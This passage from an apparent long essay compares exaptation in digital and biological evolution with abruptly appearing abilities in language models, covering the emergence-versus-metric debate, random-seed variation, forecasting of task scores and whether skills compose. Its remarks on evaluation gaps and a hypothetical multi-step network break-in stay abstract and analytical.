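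Later work in Avida supports the point about mutation rates. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) reports that populations reached lower fitness in the long run when the researchers blocked all harmful mutations. Raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially shrank this effect or removed it. Art Covert, who led the work, writes that 50 populations produced only 36 harmful mutations that later contributed to higher fitness, that 11 of these were necessary for further evolution, and that nobody could have predicted which they would be. Of the Avida results, this one probably applies least to AI, because every gradient update is meant to lower the loss.

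### Rising odds behind a flat score

A mutation can also make an ability much more likely to evolve without changing performance. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) studied Avida organisms that had to learn, within their lifetimes, which signal meant "turn left". Only 16 of 200 populations evolved to do this reliably. Ferguson and Ofria replayed evolution about 50 times from successive ancestors in four successful lines of descent and counted how often learning evolved.

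In every line, a single step raised the chance of learning by between 36 and 64 percentage points, and learning appeared between 8 and 91 steps later. At the time, two of these steps had no effect on fitness, one was helpful and one was harmful, and Ferguson and Ofria found "no obvious signal" that set them apart. In one line, the chance of learning rose above 50 per cent and then fell back to 20, apparently because later mutations broke parts that were not yet in use.

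In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) found the same mismatch between current score and chance of later success in a simpler system. They evolved 1,000 populations of programs to sort whole numbers into small, large or neither, and three populations solved the problem. In one of these, the chance of solving it jumped from 1 to 40 per cent within a generation, while the best program still passed 75 per cent of its test cases. A perfect solution evolved 36 generations later. Another population improved well beyond 75 per cent with no rise in its chance of solving the problem.

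Replays of this kind can identify the crucial step only after someone has seen the outcome, so they cannot warn of it in advance. Ferguson and Lalejini point out that running them takes longer than letting the original experiment finish. If the outcome has never happened in any run, every replay is likely to fail to produce it too, and the measured potential stays at zero.

### Abilities that nobody selected

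Avida rewarded EQU whenever it appeared. Without that reward, 20 of the 23 mutations that completed it would have been harmful, mostly because they damaged something else. The experiment therefore shows old parts forming a new function that is rewarded. It does not show how often a system acquires abilities that nothing rewards. Barve and Wagner studied that question.

A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that turns food into the substances the cell is made of. Barve and Wagner began with a model of *E. coli* containing 1,397 reactions and a catalogue of 5,906 reactions known from living things. Their program added a random reaction from the catalogue to the network and then removed one at random. It accepted the removal only if the network could still make all 63 essential building blocks from glucose alone, and otherwise tried removing a different reaction. After 5,000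 such swaps, the network no longer resembled that of *E. coli*, and the program saved it as a sample. It repeated this until it had 500 networks, which were required to share only the ability to make those building blocks from glucose.

Flux balance analysis tests whether a network can live on a given food. Let *v* be the list of rates at which the reactions run, and let *S* be a table of how many molecules of each substance each reaction uses up or makes. In steady growth nothing inside the cell piles up or runs out, so *Sv* = 0. A computer looks for the rates that make the building blocks fastest while satisfying this equation and staying within set limits. If even those rates produce no building blocks, the cell cannot grow on that food.

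Barve and Wagner then tested each glucose network on 49 other foods, one at a time. Although the sampling had never required it, 96 per cent of the networks could live on at least one of them, and the average was 4.86 foods. The team repeated the procedure for every food. Networks sampled for acetate could live on 9.75 others on average, and those sampled for deoxyadenosine, a component of DNA, on only 0.1.

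The unselected abilities arise because a network that builds 63 substances from one food needs many connected reactions, and another food can often enter the same chains partway. For example, about 93 per cent of the acetate networks could also live on pyruvate. Larger networks had more unselected abilities. When the program added only reactions whose ingredients the network already handled, the average number of these abilities in glucose networks rose from under 5 to more than 20.

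These are potential exaptations, which organisms may never have used. The model also assumed that every network had all the transporters it needed, which would have been false for citrate in Lenski's flasks. Barve and Wagner reply that most *E. coli* transporters can carry several different molecules. Outside researchers told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the study was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least in metabolism. *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism* also reports a high potential for exaptation, based on an exhaustive search of about 10¹⁵ possible versions of a cell's core metabolism.

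Wagner went further, telling the Santa Fe Institute that exaptations outnumber adaptations "several-fold". This ratio compares the one ability the sampling required with all the other abilities a network happened to have. How many of those other abilities ever become useful depends on which foods organisms encounter.

### How long an ability can wait

The ability to live on a second food makes no difference until the first runs out. So the delay between a trait's origin and its success may depend mostly on the organism's surroundings, as it may have for the early grasses Erwin describes. Wagner suggests that even complex traits such as colour vision may have gone unused for generations, and he has since called such dormant innovations "sleeping beauties".

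This delay differs from the one in the Avida replays, where learning had become likely but did not yet exist. A biologist can detect a dormant ability by giving the cell the right food, but can't use that test to detect an ability that hasn't evolved yet.

An unused ability can decay because selection does not protect it. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* attributes such losses in Lenski's bacteria mainly to the build-up of random mutations. A released AI model does not decay this way, because its parameters stay fixed unless somebody retrains it.

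### A part missing from the list

Barve and Wagner had a full list of the reactions they were working with. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes what can happen when such a list is incomplete. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. A computer changed the connections between ten transistors on a real circuit board, measured the output, and bred from the best circuits. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

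Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators at the target of 25,000 cycles a second. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which happened to stay steady enough during the two-millisecond test. The metal tracks printed on the board to connect components served as the aerial.

Bird and Layzell report that the radio's signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly, whereas How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, which presents the radio as an omen of uncontrollable AI, describes its output as a reliable sine wave. The radio was a poor oscillator that did well because the scoring was lenient and the test was short. It is still a clear example of exaptation, and an engineer listing the experiment's parts would probably have named only ten transistors and some switches.

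Other circuits came to depend on nearby lab equipment. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and circuits in earlier experiments relied on the oscilloscope that was measuring them. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers simulate only the interactions they expect to matter. A safety test of an AI agent in a simplified environment has the same weakness, because the agent's parts include whatever files, tools and network connections it can reach once people use it.

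### Could an observer have named the function?

In all these cases, old parts took on new functions, but someone who knew the parts could not necessarily have predicted the functions. Lenski and colleagues could name EQU in advance because they had chosen it, and they wrote a 19-instruction program for it by hand. There are few logical operations on two inputs, so anyone could list them all. Complete knowledge of Avida helped less when no such list existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes Avida organisms that duplicated their entire genomes by a mechanism the researchers had neither intended nor anticipated.

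An observer could also search ahead by brute force. A program of 60 instructions has 1,500 neighbours that differ by one substituted instruction (60 × 25), and a computer could run them all very quickly. For the population that Lenski's team examined most closely, a search of all single mutations would have found EQU one step early. Searching two steps ahead takes far more computation, and Ferguson and Ofria count about 56 million two-step changes for one of their programs. Even that search would have missed some of the crucial events, because in two of their lines the chance that learning would evolve jumped at a point where no program within two steps could learn.

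Prediction works best in metabolism, if the observer knows the actual reactions. Knowing only that a network can live on glucose helps little. An average pair of Barve and Wagner's glucose networks shared only 32 per cent of the extra foods that either could use, and almost a quarter of pairs shared none. Chemical similarity is also an unreliable guide. Glucose-6-phosphate is one reaction away from glucose, but 23 per cent of the glucose networks could not live on it because they processed glucose by another route. All these networks passed the selected task, living on glucose, so only their internal structure showed what else they could do.

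Researchers have tested such predictions on living cells. Many enzymes act weakly on molecules other than their main target, and *Enzyme promiscuity shapes adaptation to novel growth substrates* describes a model of *E. coli* that includes these side activities. The researchers used the model to choose five foods that the bacteria could not yet live on but might evolve to use. Populations evolved to grow on all five, some after only about 20 generations, and the model accurately predicted which genes would be involved. This is the strongest evidence here that a function can be predicted from existing parts before it evolves. But the researchers supplied the foods, so the result doesn't show that anyone could predict when the bacteria would gain these abilities in the wild.

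Similar models still make basic mistakes. *Growth Trade-Offs Accompany the Emergence of Glycolytic Metabolism in Shewanella oneidensis MR-1* notes that essentially all free-living bacteria have the enzymes to process glucose, yet many cannot grow on it. Transport is one common source of error in the models, because it is often hard to tell which molecules a transporter carries.

*Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* finds that most new metabolic abilities would require adding only a few reactions to *E. coli*'s network. This is partly why a computer can search for them by testing the likely additions against a long list of foods. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of a language model's skills, or an equation like *Sv* = 0 for how they combine.

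## Language-model abilities that seem to appear suddenly with scale

Researchers have no catalogue of a language model's skills, so they have mostly looked for new abilities in test scores. They give the same test to models of increasing size and see where the score starts to rise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an *emergent ability* as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected examples from several families of models. Other researchers soon disputed whether the jumps in scores were real. Later experiments, which trained the same model many times, suggest that both views were incomplete.

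### Scores that left chance level

Arithmetic was a leading example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. Versions of Google's LaMDA scored near zero until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

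The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, performed at chance, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault. Google later beat chance by scaling a model of the same general design to 540 billion parameters, so the earlier failures at several sizes had been poor evidence that the ability was out of reach.

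Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 tasks, a Google model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where two older models, each more than twice as large, had not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. Some of their examples were techniques, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, which helped only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the addition of large numbers as its example of a sudden ability. That jump came when people prompted models to work step by step, so scores from ordinary prompts would not have shown it.

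### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
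|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of correct steps rises by about a quarter, while the chance of a perfect result rises more than eightfold. If researchers give credit only for perfect results, steady improvement looks like a jump.

Published scores fit this explanation quite well. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition scores of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If each answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of each score, giving 22, 43 and 93 per cent. These figures rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size. The largest model is also 13 times the size of the next largest, and the rise might have looked less sudden with a few more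 models in between.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family. Scores for adding four-digit numbers jumped with model size when they marked each answer right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted how many corrections the same answers needed. They also wrote more test questions, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

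Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One required the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gave a point only if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results by the probability it assigned to the correct option, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image models that had none by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

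Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress, and that on six of their tasks the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. He was more cautious in his paper, writing that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages and that readers should not conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

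### When the task itself is all-or-nothing

A smooth score is usually better for forecasting, but it may not measure what people care about. Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten steps and any mistake ends the attempt. Raising a model's probability of getting each step right from 0.80 to 0.99 raises its chance of breaking in from about one in nine to about nine in ten. The network's owner faces that jump however researchers score the model. Avida's reward for EQU was also all-or-nothing.

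How sharp the jump is in practice depends on whether the attacker can try again. If failed attempts have no consequences and are independent, the model at 0.80 has about a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Even a model at 0.50 has about a 62 per cent chance in a thousand tries. Repeated attempts therefore make weaker models dangerous, and an evaluator who allows only one attempt per task will miss this. A defence that locks the attacker out after one failure makes the jump sharp again.

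Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic can help forecasters predict a jump in performance on a whole task by measuring success on each step separately. But small errors in the per-step estimate become large errors in the forecast. If a forecaster expects the next model to succeed on each step of a ten-step task 95 per cent of the time, give or take 2 percentage points, the forecast for the whole task runs from 48 to 74 per cent. The forecaster must also already know what the steps are.

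### The same training with different results

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, and found that models of the same size, trained on the same data, often had different abilities. Both sides of the early dispute had assumed that a model's size determines its abilities, whether smoothly or abruptly. Researchers had usually plotted only one training run at each size, which could not show this variation.

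In their main experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. Only exact answers counted. To make this learnable at all, the models wrote each answer backwards and received hints marking the position of each digit. Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds at each size, and varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads in each layer. (An attention head is a component that lets the model gather information from earlier tokens.)

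At the smallest sizes every run failed, and at the largest most succeeded. At many sizes in between, the runs split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring cluster. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a jump if one model landed in the low cluster and the next size up landed in the high one, and a gentle slope if both landed in the same cluster. On a second task, counting, with 250 seeds per size, the team picked out one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

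For addition, the most common score jumped at a particular size, but the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The main exception was between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size at which runs succeed the minimum capacity for the task. It was three layers when they varied depth and two heads when they varied width, both well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

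The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test problems. But a continuous measure can still be steep enough to split one group into two, so this result alone would not rule out the scoring as the cause.

The team's experiment with real language models used the ordinary loss on the correct answer. Training dozens of such models from scratch would have cost too much, so the team took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with varying proportions of MMLU questions. They ran the smaller model 80 times on each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice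 format. At 10 per cent, some runs scored near zero and the rest scored at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around the guessing level or better. With the larger model, every run reached that level at 10 per cent.

The two groups at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test put the chance that a single group would look so divided at less than 1 in 1,000. But the groups differed mostly in whether a model had relearned to answer in the right format, which is a modest ability. The restarts also kept nearly everything the original model had learned, so they are weaker evidence about large models trained from scratch than the number 80 suggests. Still, the general training loss of the runs formed a single smooth group, so nobody could have used it to tell which models had the ability.

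A third experiment is more relevant to behavior than to skill. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives a correct question beginning with "Does", and the second gives nonsense beginning with "Doesn't". On sentences like this, models with three layers followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70 per cent. Most models with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some that differed only in their random seed scored 0. The larger models were consistent, but their size did not determine which rule they followed. Both kinds do almost perfectly on sentences for which the two rules give the same question, so a test that used only those sentences could not tell them apart.

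In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell as models became wider and then rose again. The successful runs improved steadily with width, but fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths. When a larger model seems to lose an ability, the cause may be an unlucky run.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion can have the same effect as randomly redrawing all of them.

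### Jumps during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in language models trained from scratch on ordinary text. They used Pythia, a public set of models with copies saved throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten models at each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model at the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed.

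The probability that a model assigned to the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. It is hard to attribute this jump to the scoring method, because the measure has no cutoff and covers only one token, so it can't compound a small improvement over several steps. For most of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps out of 143,000, so the jump took less than 1 per cent of the run. However, the tasks were simple and all the models had under a billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether more complex abilities appear the same way in larger models.

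*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that safety evaluations partway through training have limited value if abilities appear suddenly, because a model that fails a dangerous task at one checkpoint may pass it at the next. The review also warns that the mechanism behind an ability can develop gradually even when the ability appears abruptly in behavior, so a model may be changing internally while its score stays flat.

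Sudden learning of this kind is compatible with a smooth scaling law. If a model picks up thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, the average loss will fall smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support this account, which Schaeffer and colleagues had found interesting.

### What one model per size can miss

Suppose the chance that a training run produces some ability rises steadily with model size, from 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. A developer trains one model of each size, starting with the smallest.

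| Where the developer first sees the ability | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.1 | 10% |
| Medium model | 0.9 × 0.4 | 36% |
| Large model | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 43% |
| Nowhere | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 11% |

Most likely, the two smaller models will fail and the largest will succeed, and the developer would probably conclude that the ability emerged at the largest size. A rival using the same methods but different random seeds might see the ability in the medium model and plot a different curve.

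Repeating the small runs would reveal the trend. Twenty-two runs of the small model would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. If each size costs ten times as much to train as the one before, those 22 runs would cost about a fifth as much as one large run. The replays of the citrate experiment relied on the same reasoning.

That warning would be well worth its cost, but only if the small model can learn the task at all. A model below the minimum capacity will never succeed, however many times the developer repeats the run. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 2,300 runs for the same 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

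### How well formulas predict scores on particular tasks

The seed experiments suggest that forecasts for single tasks should often be wrong. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a model's score followed a simple function of its loss on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. Among the other 28, scores on different tasks fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Only the last of these patterns resembles an emergent ability, so the remaining 61 per cent reflects irregularity in general and is little evidence of how common sudden jumps are.

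Some of the irregularity came from the experiments. Scores on one test of common sense were erratic in one team's models and followed a clean curve in another's, but the teams' setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A reading test seemed to have no trend in the second team's results only because that team's models were too similar to one another. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such predictions more reliable.

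A team at Apple was more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that accuracy often follows

−log Q = A/C^α

where *Q* is the accuracy after allowing for lucky guesses, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. To see how this behaves, suppose that ten times more computing power halves the right-hand side, and that a model starts at 0.16 per cent. Successive tenfold increases then bring it to 4, 20, 45, 67 and 82 per cent. The formula is perfectly smooth, yet the first two models would seem to have almost none of the ability.

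Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of larger ones, trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. The predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on school mathematics problems. This is good accuracy for planning, but when fitting the formula they left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too noisy. In the invented example, that would exclude the first two models and start the curve at 20 per cent, when the ability is already plain. The method is therefore much less suited to predicting an ability's first appearance than to forecasting its growth afterwards.

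All three researchers behind the 39 per cent figure later helped build a predictor that does not rely on the average loss, because averaging discards useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of other models. It used the probabilities a model gave to 256,000 separate tokens, along with the model's task scores from the first fifth of training, to predict the scores for the rest. Across 66 tasks, its predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though the formula used the true future loss. The formula's error was about four times as large on models with unfamiliar designs and training data as on familiar ones.

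This progress weakens any claim that task scores are inherently unpredictable. The network also gave each prediction a range meant to contain the true score 80 per cent of the time, and the ranges did so 77.6 per cent of the time. But an average error of 2 points across 66 ordinary tasks could include a large error on one task that mattered. And the network learned from histories of abilities that developers already measure, so its accuracy on these is little evidence of how well it would predict abilities that nobody has tested for.

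Measuring computing power also misses much of what developers now do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training after the main run often draws out abilities the model already had, so models built with similar computing power can perform very differently. Combined capability indexes are attractive partly because scores averaged over many tasks are steadier, but averaging smooths over the differences at issue here.

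### What deserves the word "emergence"

Krakauer and colleagues object to how both sides of this dispute use the word "emergent". In physics, a property is emergent when a system reorganizes so that a simpler description can predict its behavior. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows without tracking molecules. By this definition, a sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may do nothing until someone adds the last control loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its function emergent.

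They ask for evidence from inside the network, such as a compressed internal model of the subject or a new set of basic elements from which the network builds its answers. They consider such evidence especially important for language models because training adjusts every parameter to fit a vast body of human writing. An ability that surprises a model's developers may already have been in that text, in which case training in effect programmed it.

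Havlík, by contrast, considers the abilities of neural networks genuinely emergent. He argues that an ability such as recognizing cats belongs to the network as a whole, and that nobody can derive it from the simple arithmetic of single neurons. This standard seems too easy to meet, because any large trained network would pass it, including one whose abilities all grew slowly and predictably. It therefore can't help forecast when an ability will arrive.

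The physicist's definition matters less for judging danger than for explaining how the models work. The unfinished program illustrates recombination well, since the last part brings the others into use. If it were a program for breaking into computers, it would do the same harm whether or not it met the definition. But the demand to look inside the network is useful, because internal structure might be visible before the ability is. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt Krakauer and colleagues' standard and ask whether a small internal mechanism tracks an ability, and whether altering that mechanism changes the behavior. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but have yet to look for them in most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

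## Whether skill in the parts predicts skill in the whole

An evaluator can test a model's skills one at a time, such as reading a manual, writing network code or finding a bug, but there are too many combinations of skills to test them all. Individual tests would be much more useful if skill in the parts predicted skill in the whole. Theorists have given good reasons to expect that it does, but in several recent experiments, models that had mastered each part failed when they had to use two at once.

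### Why better prediction should help with combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that if language draws on 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than any training text could cover. A model that can handle even a tenth of these sets must be combining skills in ways it did not see in training.

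Arora and Goyal treat each passage of text as if someone had picked a few skills at random and written something that requires all of them to understand. One of their examples is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Working out who "they" are requires grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. A model that gives both readings equal probability will often predict the surrounding text badly. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that the avoidable loss, meaning the part above the constant *E* in the scaling law, closely tracks how much a model misunderstands. In the law they use, increasing both parameters and training text tenfold roughly halves the avoidable loss.

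Suppose a model misunderstands 10 per cent of passages. Because each passage mixes skills at random, only a limited share of the skills can have a high error rate. Now suppose a model ten times larger misunderstands 5 per cent. If we join its passages into random pairs, at most 10 per cent of the joined passages contain a mistake. Each joined passage uses twice as many skills, which we can group into random pairs. The limit on errors for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one, and another tenfold increase in size extends it to sets of four.

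If this is right, skill in combinations follows skill in the parts after a round or two of scaling, and its appearance shouldn't be very surprising. But the guarantee holds only on average, so the model can still be bad at some combinations, and the guarantee doesn't identify which ones. It also covers only answering questions about passages like those in the training text, which is much easier than carrying out a plan. Real text also clusters by subject, and although Arora and Goyal extend the argument to separate clusters, they can't predict how fast the loss falls in each one.

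### The last part to arrive

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) watched a combination appear while training diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training set contained only some of the eight combinations, and a small blue triangle differed from every training picture in at least two properties.

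The model drew rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but it made nearly everything red until about the tenth. By the twentieth pass it could use blue in combinations that differed from a training picture in one property. Small blue triangles appeared abruptly at around the fortieth. Measuring shape, size and colour separately showed that colour had delayed the combination. A correct picture needed all three to be right at once, so their probabilities multiply, as they do for all-or-nothing scores.

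An observer who measured the parts could have identified which one was missing. They could have predicted the timing less exactly, because the model could already use blue in easier combinations about 20 passes earlier.

Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for how long such a combination takes. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each of *n* skills at every step, and never forgets one, then the chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is

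P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With *p* at 0.1, that chance passes one half after 7 steps for one skill, 26 for ten skills and 48 for a hundred. A combination of a hundred skills therefore takes only about seven times as long as a single skill. Most combinations would become available within a fairly short period, and Okawa and colleagues expect an "explosion of capabilities" if training continues long enough.

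The formula assumes that a model can combine skills as soon as it has them, but this assumption failed in another experiment by Okawa and colleagues. One property appeared in training only on small triangles, and the model then drew a small triangle whenever it received the code for that property, even when the rest of the request called for a circle. Further training on some of the missing combinations did not fix the problem. They warn that results from such simple pictures may not carry over to large models.

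### How scattered links join into one network

In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) treat a model's skills as points in a network and link two skills if the model can combine them directly. They then apply percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join up across a whole network.

Imagine 1,000 skills with no links. The first few links mostly join single skills into pairs, and later ones build clusters of three or four. As the clusters grow, a new link becomes more likely to join two of them. What happens next depends on the average number of links per skill. Start at any skill and follow its links outward. If each skill leads on average to fewer than one new skill, the trail soon dies out and every cluster stays small. If each leads to more than one, the trail can spread through much of the network, as an epidemic does when each patient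 infects more than one other person. A giant cluster therefore forms when

pS > 1

where *S* is the number of skills and *p* is the chance that any given pair has a link. The share of skills in the giant cluster, γ, satisfies γ = 1 − e^(−pSγ).

| Average links per skill | Links among 1,000 skills | Share of skills in the giant cluster | Chance that three random skills are all in it |
|---|---|---|---|
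| 0.5 | 250 | No giant cluster | About 0 |
| 1.1 | 550 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 750 | 58% | 20% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 80% | 51% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 94% | 83% |

(The percentages are for very large networks. With only 1,000 skills, the change around one link per skill is less sharp.)

The threshold is 500 links, only about one in a thousand possible pairs. Between 500 and 750 links, the giant cluster grows to include more than half of all skills, but an evaluator testing random pairs would see the share that work directly rise only from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent.

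*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses the figure in the last column as a lower bound on the chance that a model can combine the three skills. This assumes that a model that can combine A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. Nobody has checked this by mapping which pairs of skills a large model can combine.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tested a related prediction on small language models. They invented a language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes that determined which pairings were valid, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. They trained the models on only some of the valid pairings and measured when the models began to accept valid pairings they had never seen. Percolation theory predicts that the training needed grows with the square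 root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it. When the team varied the number of properties, the point at which the models began to accept unseen pairings moved as predicted. Memorizing the pairings in the training text could have scored at most about 20 per cent, and the models reached 30 to 35 per cent.

The theory predicted when the model's knowledge would become connected, but it did less well at predicting when the model could use that knowledge to put scrambled sentences back in order. Quadrupling the number of properties delayed the improvement on this task about eightfold, and Lubana and colleagues could not explain why.

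### Two skills in one call

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) describes a direct test of whether a model can use two skills together. The researchers used open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and kept those parameters fixed. They taught each new skill by training a soft prompt, a block of numbers placed before the input that takes up the space of 20 tokens. Six skills altered strings of digits, and six others edited the name or total in a record. For example, shifting left turns 26647378 into 66473782, and swapping neighbouring digits then gives 66747328.

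To test a pair of skills, the researchers put both soft prompts in front of the same input and asked for the final answer in a single run of the model. They also tried two runs, giving the output from the first soft prompt back to the model with the second.

| Task and model | Correct in one call | Correct over two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
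| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

Nearly all the skills worked well alone, so multiplying the accuracies of the two skills in each pair would suggest that most pairs should succeed. The 88.2 per cent figure includes one training run in which a skill had failed, and rises to 98.1 per cent without that run. In a single call, the largest model did no better than the smallest.

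A control shows that the models could do two operations in one call. The researchers paired the new digit skills with operations that the underlying model already knew and that had appeared alongside those skills in training. Median accuracy on these pairs was 100 per cent in both orders for all four digit models.

On two models, the researchers trained skills alongside other soft prompts until the pairs reached median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 per cent. They then replaced each partner with a different soft prompt for the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90 per cent alone, but the new pairs' accuracies fell to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent. The skills had mostly become compatible with particular blocks of numbers rather than with the operations those blocks performed.

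These models are small, store skills in an unusual way, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers described the record edits in ordinary words with worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well making both edits in one call as in two on 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields. It still had trouble with the six pairs in which the order of the edits mattered.

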